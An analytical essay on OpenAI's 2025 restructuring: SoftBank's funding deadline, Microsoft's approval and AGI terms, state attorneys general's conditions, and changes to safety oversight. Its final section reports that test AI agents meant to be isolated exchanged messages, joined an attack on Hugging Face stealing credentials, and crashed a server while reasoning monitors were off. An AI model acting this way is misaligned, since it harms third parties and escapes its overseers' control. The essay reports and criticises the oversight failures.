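The usual figure for the money at stake is $20 billion, half of the total. SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, gave that figure on 13 May 2025, according to a transcript of the *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported a different version from an unnamed source, in which SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion and OpenAI could look for other investors to add to that.

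SoftBank's release suggests a smaller loss. SoftBank wrote that if OpenAI missed the deadline, passing on $10 billion of the December payment to co-investors would not reduce SoftBank's own $10 billion commitment. The co-investors' money would therefore come on top of SoftBank's. Goto confirmed this in August when asked about the fallback. He said in SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that syndication would "continue as planned" and that only SoftBank's own December investment would fall, to $10 billion.

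The table sets out both of Goto's accounts in billions of dollars. The May column assumes that co-investors would have paid nothing in December.

| Payment | Recapitalization completed | Not completed, by Goto's May account | Not completed, by Goto's August account |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, from SoftBank | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| April, from co-investors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| December, from SoftBank | 22.5 | 10 | 10 |
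| December, from co-investors | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 27.5 |

OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion according to the May account and $12.5 billion according to the August one. The August account is better evidence because it is consistent with the release. But the co-investors might have backed out, and SoftBank has not published their terms. Half the investment, the share commonly said to have depended on the restructuring, is best read as the most OpenAI could have lost.

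Even the smaller sum was large for OpenAI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion (CSET, 2024). A shortfall of $12.5 billion was two and a half times the expected loss.

SoftBank also had a lot at stake in the recapitalization. Goto said in August that SoftBank would make the December investment at the price agreed in March, whatever OpenAI was then worth. By 30 September the right to invest at that price was worth $8.0 billion, according to SoftBank's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2025). If a missed deadline had ended SoftBank's right to invest the last $12.5 billion, it would have lost a proportional share of that value, about $4.4 billion. The condition began as protection for SoftBank, but by the autumn SoftBank would have lost money by using it.

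SoftBank financed its April investment with a one-year bridge loan. For the December payment, it reportedly sold $5.8 billion of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and $4.8 billion in T-Mobile US, and borrowed $11.5 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These sums add up to $22.1 billion, close to the $22.5 billion it paid, although Goto had said in August that SoftBank had not set aside the T-Mobile money for any particular investment. Because SoftBank had sold listed shares and borrowed against others, it had an ordinary reason to want OpenAI shares that it could one day sell.

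### Who wanted the change first

Investors had set such a condition before SoftBank did in 2025. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could ask for their money back if the company had not changed its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* cited a Reuters report that only some investors had this right and that they could also renegotiate. SoftBank and Microsoft both took part in the round, but neither article names the investors who held the right.

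The 2024 clause was harsher than SoftBank's condition in one respect: it could have forced OpenAI to return money it had probably already spent, while SoftBank's condition only limited money OpenAI had not yet received. But the 2024 clause gave OpenAI until October 2026, and SoftBank moved the deadline up by about nine months, to the end of 2025.

OpenAI announced its own plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 27 December 2024, three months before it signed with SoftBank. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. GeekWire found in the court files that the plan's internal name was Project Watershed. In the announcement, quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI wrote that it needed to raise "more capital than we imagined" and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural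 bespokeness".

This sequence counts in SoftBank's favor, because SoftBank asked for a change OpenAI already intended to make. But OpenAI intended to make it largely because investors had asked, so its intention was part of the same bargaining and doesn't cancel the investors' demand.

SoftBank's terms also weaken OpenAI's claim that investors *needed* ordinary equity. SoftBank was willing to put $17.5 billion of its own money into OpenAI even if the old waterfall was still in place after the deadline. It may have expected OpenAI to convert later. Still, the caps limited how much SoftBank would invest but did not stop it from investing.

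### Nonprofit control and the limits of the condition

SoftBank's published terms required a financial change at OpenAI but did not require an end to the nonprofit's control. The difference was easy to miss at the time because OpenAI was planning both. Ghaffary reported on 1 April 2025 that OpenAI intended to make its for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit by the end of the year.

That part of the plan met opposition within weeks. More than 30 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and nine former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Fortune reported. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was not itself the mission (Not for Private Gain (2025)). If so, raising more money to build AGI faster could not by itself justify handing control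 to a for-profit company.

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Bret Taylor, the board chair, wrote that the directors had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI kept the change SoftBank had asked for, replacing the capped-profit arrangement with what Altman, in a letter to employees, called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI (2025)).

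SoftBank did not object to the revised restructuring. Goto told reporters on 13 May that "nothing has really changed" and that keeping the nonprofit in control was "something that we expected". He repeated that OpenAI had to finish by the end of the year, according to a report carried by NBC DFW. Altman had already said that SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion (The Decoder (2025)). PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us".

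This is good evidence for reading the condition narrowly. SoftBank paid in full in December while the nonprofit was still formally in control, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion subject only to customary closing conditions (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). Some doubt remains because SoftBank has published only a summary of the contract, and its annual report, *Toward the ASI Era*, mentions "certain closing conditions including the recapitalization", so there were probably others. Goto also had a reason to sound relaxed in May, because he had to reassure lenders and shareholders.

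### What the nonprofit gave up

A financial change can still matter to a charity's mission. The recapitalization ended the nonprofit's claim on any profit left after investors reached their caps, a claim that would have been worth most if AGI proved as profitable as its builders hoped. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that a PBC does not limit how much an investor can make.

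Suppose the combined caps on payouts to investors and employees came to $250 billion, roughly the limit for the whole partnership in 2019. If OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the caps, compared with $78 billion from 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion under the caps but only $260 billion from the shares. The shares are better for the nonprofit if total payouts stay below about 1.35 times the combined caps, and worse above that.

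The true caps were probably much higher by 2025, since OpenAI had taken on new investors and Microsoft's limit was rising by 20% a year. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $500 billion of a $1 trillion total, still nearly twice what its shares would bring. This calculation leaves out later share sales, which will reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake, and the nonprofit's ability to sell shares long before OpenAI pays out any profit.

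The nonprofit gave up a claim that was likely to have value only if OpenAI became enormously successful, and received one that has value even if its success is moderate. A charity that needs money for its programmes might reasonably prefer this. But the caps were meant for enormous success, and OpenAI gave only a brief reason for removing them. Altman wrote that the old structure made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". His argument has some force, because competition makes huge profits less likely for any single company, but it doesn't explain why investors should keep the surplus if the profits come anyway.

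SoftBank's published condition required the exchange but did not set the nonprofit's share. OpenAI negotiated the share separately, and on 11 September Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion.

### How the two powers interlocked

The recapitalization could not go ahead without Microsoft's approval. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive who confirmed this, also testified that Microsoft had "no role, to be super clear", which was true of the board but not of the restructuring.

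GeekWire reported that the SoftBank investment, known internally as Project Sakura, could not proceed without the recapitalization. This is slightly too strong, because SoftBank would have paid $10 billion in December anyway. But the rest of the money depended on the recapitalization, which needed Microsoft's approval.

SoftBank had no power to block OpenAI's restructuring, but its funding condition made it more expensive for OpenAI if someone else did. Before March 2025, a refusal by Microsoft would have left OpenAI with an awkward structure. Afterwards, it would also have cost OpenAI $12.5 billion to $20 billion, on a date Microsoft could read in SoftBank's release. The deadline therefore strengthened Microsoft's position, though SoftBank had no reason to want that.

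In May the Financial Times described Microsoft as the key holdout, NBC DFW reported. No published document records Microsoft threatening to refuse approval altogether. That threat would have been weak, because Ghaffary lists Microsoft among SoftBank's co-investors, and refusing would have damaged a company it was still buying into. A threat to delay was more plausible. On 11 September Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle final terms, and they closed the deal on 28 October, two days after the deadline.

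Earlier that month SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion, on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring. The Information took this to mean that SoftBank expected the restructuring to succeed. SoftBank paid on 26 December. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), co-investors contributed $11 billion, a little more than planned, which brought the total to $41 billion, and SoftBank ended up with about 11% of OpenAI.

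### What Microsoft obtained

Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on how large a share of the new company would replace Microsoft's capped claims. GeekWire found that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and that Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, had valued it at $353 billion.

Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, probably chose a lower value for OpenAI than Goldman did because a capped claim is worth a larger fraction of a small company than of a big one. If Microsoft's claims were worth $50 billion, for example, they would make up between 28% and 41% of OpenAI at Morgan Stanley's values but only 14% at Goldman's. The companies settled on 32.5%, which new shares from recent funding rounds had diluted to about 27% by the time the deal closed. Both banks' estimates were far below the $500 billion at which the market valued OpenAI in October.

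In their joint statement, the companies described the rest of the agreement (OpenAI (2025)).

| Subject | Before | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | Limited by caps | 27% of the shares, worth about $135 billion, with no cap |
| Use of OpenAI's models | Ended for future models if the nonprofit board declared AGI | Runs through 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Deciding whether AGI exists | The nonprofit board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
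| Cloud computing | Microsoft had the right of first refusal on new business | Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's interface for software developers until the panel verifies AGI.

Microsoft made real concessions in return. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, to release some models that anyone can download, and to serve American national security customers from any cloud. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Before the deal, Microsoft's exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing had already loosened, but its right of first refusal still let it match any rival offer.

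### When a condition becomes undue pressure

By the baseline test for telling threats from offers, SoftBank made an offer. OpenAI had no claim on SoftBank's money, and refusing the offer would have left OpenAI where it was before. A company may decline to invest in a charity's business because it dislikes the terms, and may say which terms it would prefer. Many people who object to SoftBank's condition would praise a donor who gave money only to laboratories with stricter safety rules. So the objection must be to what SoftBank asked for or the circumstances in which it asked.

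An offer of money can be wrong if it invites someone to betray a duty to other people. A bank may lend to a family trust on the condition that the trustee simplifies the trust's rules if the court supervising the trust can refuse the change, but not if the bank wants the trustee to make the change without telling the court. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were in the trustee's position, and the attorneys general supervised them. SoftBank published its condition within a day of signing, and the condition did not require OpenAI to go ahead if the attorneys general objected. On this point SoftBank behaved better than Microsoft had in 2023, when it discussed future directors in a private message thread.

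Another worry is that once a company relies on one backer, the backer can add demands that the company would have rejected at the start. SoftBank supplied $30 billion of the $41 billion, or 73%. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Helps Drive up Profits for Japanese Backer SoftBank*, Atul Goyal, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, put SoftBank's share of the cash that OpenAI raised over a year at nearly 85% of about $70 billion, a total too large to describe the 2025 round alone. But SoftBank set its condition before it made the April payment and did not publicly add to it afterwards. Goto also said in May that $20 billion was "still big enough" and that a smaller investment would not change the relationship, which does not sound like an attempt to frighten OpenAI.

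OpenAI's need for money is harder to assess, because much of it came from OpenAI's own plans. Altman wrote in May that serving everyone who wanted its products would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. In October and November OpenAI promised to spend $288 billion with Microsoft and Amazon alone. Even $20 billion looks small next to those figures. OpenAI still needed the money, but SoftBank did not create that need and was not obliged to meet it on the terms OpenAI liked best.

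OpenAI's lawyers presented its need for capital as part of its mission. They wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 15 May that OpenAI had changed its structure to pursue its mission against competitors "focused on private gain" (OpenAI (2025)). If a safety-minded laboratory must stay at the frontier to have any influence, a condition that helps it raise money serves the charity. Critics answer that the same argument would excuse any concession to investors, because there will always be competitors with more money.

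Page Hedley, who helped to write the open letter, said on a Lawfare podcast that he was surprised people were not more upset, since resisting a moment like this was "the whole point of those safeguards". OpenAI designed its structure in 2019 for a time when investors would want more than the caps allowed, then changed it when that time came. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI, which had told investors in writing that its duty to the Charter came first. The criticism is weaker against SoftBank, because an investor who asks a charity to drop a safeguard may fairly expect the charity to refuse if the safeguard is essential.

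Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, was also dissatisfied, but he told Axios that the existing arrangement had already "failed to uphold the enterprise's nonprofit mission" since the November 2023 crisis. If he was right, SoftBank's condition did not break a working safeguard, although ending the caps still took away the nonprofit's claim on extreme profits.

SoftBank wrote in its release that it wanted to capture the benefits of OpenAI's growth in the value of its own assets, but it did not say why the waterfall had to be removed. It probably wanted to be able to sell its stake. Goto said in August that SoftBank used its Vision Funds for investments with a clear route to a stock market listing or another exit, and SoftBank later made the December payment through Vision Fund 2. A capped claim in a partnership is difficult to list on a stock exchange. Wanting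 to be able to sell is a respectable commercial reason, and SoftBank would have been easier to defend if it had given it.

### The deadline and the attorneys general

The condition put pressure on people who were not party to it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose job was to protect the charity, could have blocked the restructuring. But if they took too long, the charity's company could lose billions. They got OpenAI's revised plan in May 2025, just under eight months before SoftBank's deadline at the end of the year. Under the 2024 clause they would have had about 17 months.

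OpenAI had a motive to use the deadline this way. Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained the letter to Bonta, concluded that OpenAI apparently most feared anything that would slow its fundraising. A company facing a regulator can gain from committing itself to a deadline, because it can then say truthfully that delay will be expensive. SoftBank may have wanted the deadline only to protect its money, but OpenAI agreed to it and was the one negotiating with the regulators.

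But the deadline also weakened OpenAI's position with the regulators, because it needed their agreement by December and they were not obliged to give it. An attorney general worried about the charity's finances would feel hurried, while one worried mainly about its purpose could ask for more and wait. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said in May that she would check whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control" over the company.

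The result suggests that the regulators used their advantage. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they obtained 20 concessions, several of them about safety, before agreeing not to object. In May the signatories had said only that the revised plan "might be a step in the right direction" (Not for Private Gain, 2025). They now called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. The regulators also finished two months early, so they were not forced into a last-minute decision. They might have obtained more with another year, but there is no way to test that.

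SoftBank could easily have reduced this risk. It had already allowed for an extension into early 2026 in some circumstances. If those included an unfinished regulatory review, SoftBank could have said so publicly, and the attorneys general would have known that taking their time would not cost the charity anything. If they did not include regulatory delay, the deadline is harder to defend.

### Microsoft's price for its consent

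Microsoft was entitled to use its approval right. OpenAI had granted it in exchange for a billion dollars, so that its largest investor could protect itself when OpenAI changed the rules. OpenAI wanted to give Microsoft shares in place of its capped claims, which had a definite order of payment, and the right was meant to let Microsoft insist on a fair exchange.

It is harder to judge what else Microsoft could properly ask for. A legitimate power can be misused by tying it to an unrelated demand, as in blackmail. OpenAI's $250 billion of cloud purchases was at least partly payment for the right of first refusal that Microsoft gave up in the same agreement, so it was not clearly an unrelated demand. The published terms don't show how the companies valued each item, and OpenAI would have needed enormous amounts of computing from some provider anyway.

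The AGI terms are more troubling. The board was charged with making AGI benefit everyone, and its strongest contractual power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, was the right to cut it off from future models by declaring AGI. *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*, a Bloomberg report, described what would happen after AGI as a major sticking point in the months of talks. Microsoft secured access through 2032 whether or not anyone declares AGI.

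Microsoft had a fair complaint about the old clause. OpenAI could end its partner's rights by declaring AGI under a vague definition, and its board might have been tempted to do so just to escape an inconvenient contract. An independent panel is a sensible answer to that. But a finding of AGI no longer ends Microsoft's access to the models. It affects the revenue share, the exclusive hosting right and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which ends in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft could have accepted the panel and still agreed to lose access to the models if the panel confirmed AGI, as the original clause provided.

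The strongest criticism of Microsoft's conduct in 2025 is that Microsoft held a veto over a change OpenAI badly wanted and had to complete by SoftBank's deadline, and came away free of a restriction that the charity had placed on it. OpenAI agreed to the new terms and got valuable freedoms in return. But the people the restriction was supposed to benefit were represented in the negotiation only by the nonprofit board and the attorneys general.

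### Compared with November 2023

The two episodes put very different kinds of pressure on the board. In 2023 the directors faced losing nearly all their staff within days, and nobody outside the negotiations could examine what Microsoft had promised. In 2025 SoftBank's condition could at worst have left OpenAI with $20 billion instead of $40 billion, nine months after the terms became public. That gave critics time to organise and regulators time to change the plan. By the standard that an outsider must not make a board unable to use its powers, SoftBank did nothing wrong, because the directors could have kept the profit caps and still had a company to run.

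However, much of the defence of both backers' conduct in 2025 rests on OpenAI's consent, which came from a board that emerged from the 2023 crisis. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on when Altman returned. Axios wrote in May 2025 that Altman had the board "much more tightly under his control". Altman had discussed board candidates with Microsoft's executives, and Nadella had answered "No" to at least one. Microsoft later bargained over the recapitalization with a company whose board membership it had tried to influence.

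The board showed some independence when it decided to keep nonprofit control, though by Taylor's account it did so after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general. Nothing published shows the directors resisting investors on the profit caps or Microsoft on the AGI clause. A board more independent of Altman might have accepted the same terms, since the deal brought real funding and the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion. But it would probably have asked for a public explanation of why the nonprofit should give up its claim on the largest profits, and OpenAI has never given a full one.

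## Comparing OpenAI's safety oversight before and after

In November 2023 Microsoft helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's nonprofit board, and in 2025 Microsoft and SoftBank bargained over a structure that reduced the nonprofit's control. How much damage this did depends on what happened to safety oversight. Safety oversight here means that people whose duty is to OpenAI's mission can learn of risky decisions, delay or stop them, and remove whoever makes them.

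Safety oversight at OpenAI declined if judged only by the power to fire the chief executive, but improved if judged only by written safety duties. The table therefore applies the same six questions to four points in time: October 2023, just before the firing; mid-2024, under the new directors; the months after the recapitalization of October 2025; and late 2026.

| Question | October 2023 | Mid-2024 | After October 2025 | Late 2026 |
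|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The nonprofit board, directly | The nonprofit board, directly | The PBC's board, whose directors the Foundation appoints and can remove | The same |
| Who can stop a release? | The nonprofit board, with no regular procedure | The nonprofit board, advised by a committee that included Altman | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, without Altman | The same; the committee has formally asked for two delays |
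| Whom must the directors serve? | The mission, in every decision | The mission, in every decision | The mission alone for nonprofit directors; for PBC directors, the mission alone only on safety and security | The same |
| What are they told? | What executives chose to report | Executives' reports, plus a hotline for staff | Briefings on major releases; the committee's chair sees what PBC directors see | The same, but it is unclear what the committee knew before the July 2026 security incident |
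| Do they know the field? | Yes, several did | Altman did; no safety specialist | One safety specialist | Two safety specialists |
| Who can enforce the rules from outside? | Attorneys general, under general charity law | The same | Attorneys general, under specific written terms as well | The same, plus penalties under a new California AI law |

The nonprofit lost direct control over the chief executive and most business decisions. In exchange, one of its committees gained a defined power over AI models and has used it.

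### The new directors and the inquiry

The 2023 board included Ilya Sutskever, one of the world's leading AI researchers, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at CSET. The three directors who sat on the board after the crisis came from software companies and economics. The board was charged with making AGI safe for humanity, but for more than eight months it had nobody whose main field was AI safety, until OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models.

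The law firm WilmerHale carried out the inquiry into Altman that the departing directors had secured. Working for a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI announced the conclusions on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

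OpenAI published a summary of these findings but no written report, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale dealt with the complaint that Altman had misreported which additions to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. The summary explained why the directors acted, but did not settle whether they had been told the truth. The finding that the directors had acted within their discretion supports them more than the outcome did, since it means the board had the power it used.

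The choice of supervisors for the inquiry added to the doubt, because employees who wanted Altman back had proposed Taylor, and Altman had accepted Summers. Neither fact shows that the inquiry was biased, and a published report would have dispelled most of the suspicion.

Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors, on the day OpenAI announced the findings. Chief executives often sit on their companies' boards, and Altman had done so before he was fired, so his formal position was no stronger than in October 2023. The new board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave it a source of information independent of Altman.

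### The safety teams

OpenAI's safety teams mattered because part-time directors depend on staff to tell them about risks. The teams did not provide oversight themselves, because their members could not overrule management.

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned, and OpenAI closed that team too. It had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

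*OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners critical of the company, counts four team closures in about two years, including Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintained that it still existed.

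When a company closes a safety team, the members may continue their work elsewhere in it, but directors lose a group whose leader can bring them bad news without going through the people responsible for a product.

The campaigners also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, citing the wording of a mission statement. The legally binding version is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI promised California in 2025 not to change that version, which Delaware's attorney general described as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The new wording may show what OpenAI wants to emphasise, but it does not change the directors' duty.

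### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, the month the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, who as chief executive was helping to review the safety of decisions he was responsible for.

OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when it announced that the committee would become an independent body under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired American general, as members. Executives would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The directors set out the committee's powers in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

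This gave the directors no new formal power, since the nonprofit controlled the whole company and could already stop any release. But the old board had no set occasion to use that power. Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and managers from OpenAI and Microsoft ran the body that reviewed new models. Because the committee expects a briefing before each major release, it will at least notice if it doesn't get one.

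Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence. This broad view of the job is sensible for products that so many people use, but it gives a few part-time directors a lot to cover.

### What Delaware and California required

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of the state's review to 9 October 2024. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her office credits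 its own "engagement and prompting", and California's, for OpenAI's decision to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract signed on behalf of both sides, contains the state's terms. The two sets of terms largely match.

**Appointing and removing directors.** The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the PBC. As long as it keeps them, only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC's board hires and dismisses the chief executive. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss Altman and the PBC's directors refused, it would first have to replace some of them, whereas in October 2023 the nonprofit board could have dismissed him itself.

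Shareholders can now also remove PBC directors, which they could not do in 2023. Not for Private Gain, the group behind the open letter against the original plan, found in OpenAI's corporate filings that this takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. Delaware companies usually let a simple majority of shareholders remove directors, so OpenAI's investors have less power to do so than investors normally have.

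The vote would have been hard to win with the stakes held at the end of 2025. The Foundation had about 26% of the shares at the recapitalization, Microsoft had about 27%, and SoftBank had about 11% after its December payment. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes, including both Microsoft's and SoftBank's. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, it would need only about 78%.

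On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule binds the directors because it is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, whereas the purple box in the 2019 paperwork was a warning to investors.

The rule is narrower than the old duty, which required the nonprofit's directors, who controlled the whole business, to put the mission first in everything. Not for Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other areas where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has also not published its definition of a safety or security issue. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had examined OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, where the definition would matter.

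The committee stays with the nonprofit. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings and must receive all the information that PBC directors regularly receive. The nonprofit must also notify California before materially changing the committee's powers.

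**Outside enforcement.** The nonprofit must notify both states before major governance changes. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a cut in its own appointment rights. California can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and senior executives must be available to meet state officials every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

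This clearly improves on 2023, when the states could rely only on general charity law and would have had to discover a problem for themselves. But CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal full of loopholes, and the text partly supports them. The states receive notice but have no veto, so a state that objected would have to go to court. The PBC's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and the list of steps that require notice does not mention this by name, although the entry on a change of control would probably cover it.

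### The Foundation's position in late 2026

Both states required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be off the PBC's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. In July 2026 OpenAI instead appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

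OpenAI met the deadline with seven weeks to spare. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated advanced AI models for the American government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. California's agreement refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version omits that word, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met.

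Christiano seems an unlikely choice if management wanted a friendly overseer. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce that risk.

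Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors nevertheless also sit on the PBC's board. If the three members named with Kolter in 2024 are still on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano there too. Those three must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, but PBC directors also have duties to shareholders in their other decisions.

The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns, but its protection against a shareholder vote weakens as its percentage falls. At the end of 2025 its equity was worth about $140.2 billion, and it held rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not for Private Gain put the holding at close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen below 26%,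 since OpenAI has sold more shares, including $30 billion worth that SoftBank agreed to buy in February.

The nonprofit's rights to further shares take effect if the PBC's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution when the committee reviews a model. The concern is reasonable, but the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps created a similar incentive.

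A listing would put these arrangements under more pressure, since buyers of the shares will want their votes to count. The state agreements do not lapse if OpenAI goes public. The PBC would still need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some it may issue in acquisitions. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

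### Two delayed models

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 is the clearest evidence that the committee uses its power. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said he had met no pushback.

The two formal delays Kolter described in his testimony are evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. In one of the more sweeping criticisms, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no such evidence. Kolter did not identify the models or explain the committee's reasons, however, and he had an interest in presenting the committee as effective.

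The lack of pushback can mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Delaying a model by a week is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling it while a competitor releases its own. So far there is no public case of the committee stopping a release that Altman insisted on.

### The Hugging Face incident

A harder test began on the day Kolter testified. OpenAI later said that AI agents it was testing had been exchanging messages on an improvised board inside its systems since 12 May. Not for Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures and other public records, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It reports that around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and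 stole internal credentials and private code.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

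OpenAI has promised that the committee will oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing. The committee receives regular briefings on major releases, but this incident happened during internal testing, before there was a release to approve. The committee's formal powers also cover model development, so it could have intervened if it had known.

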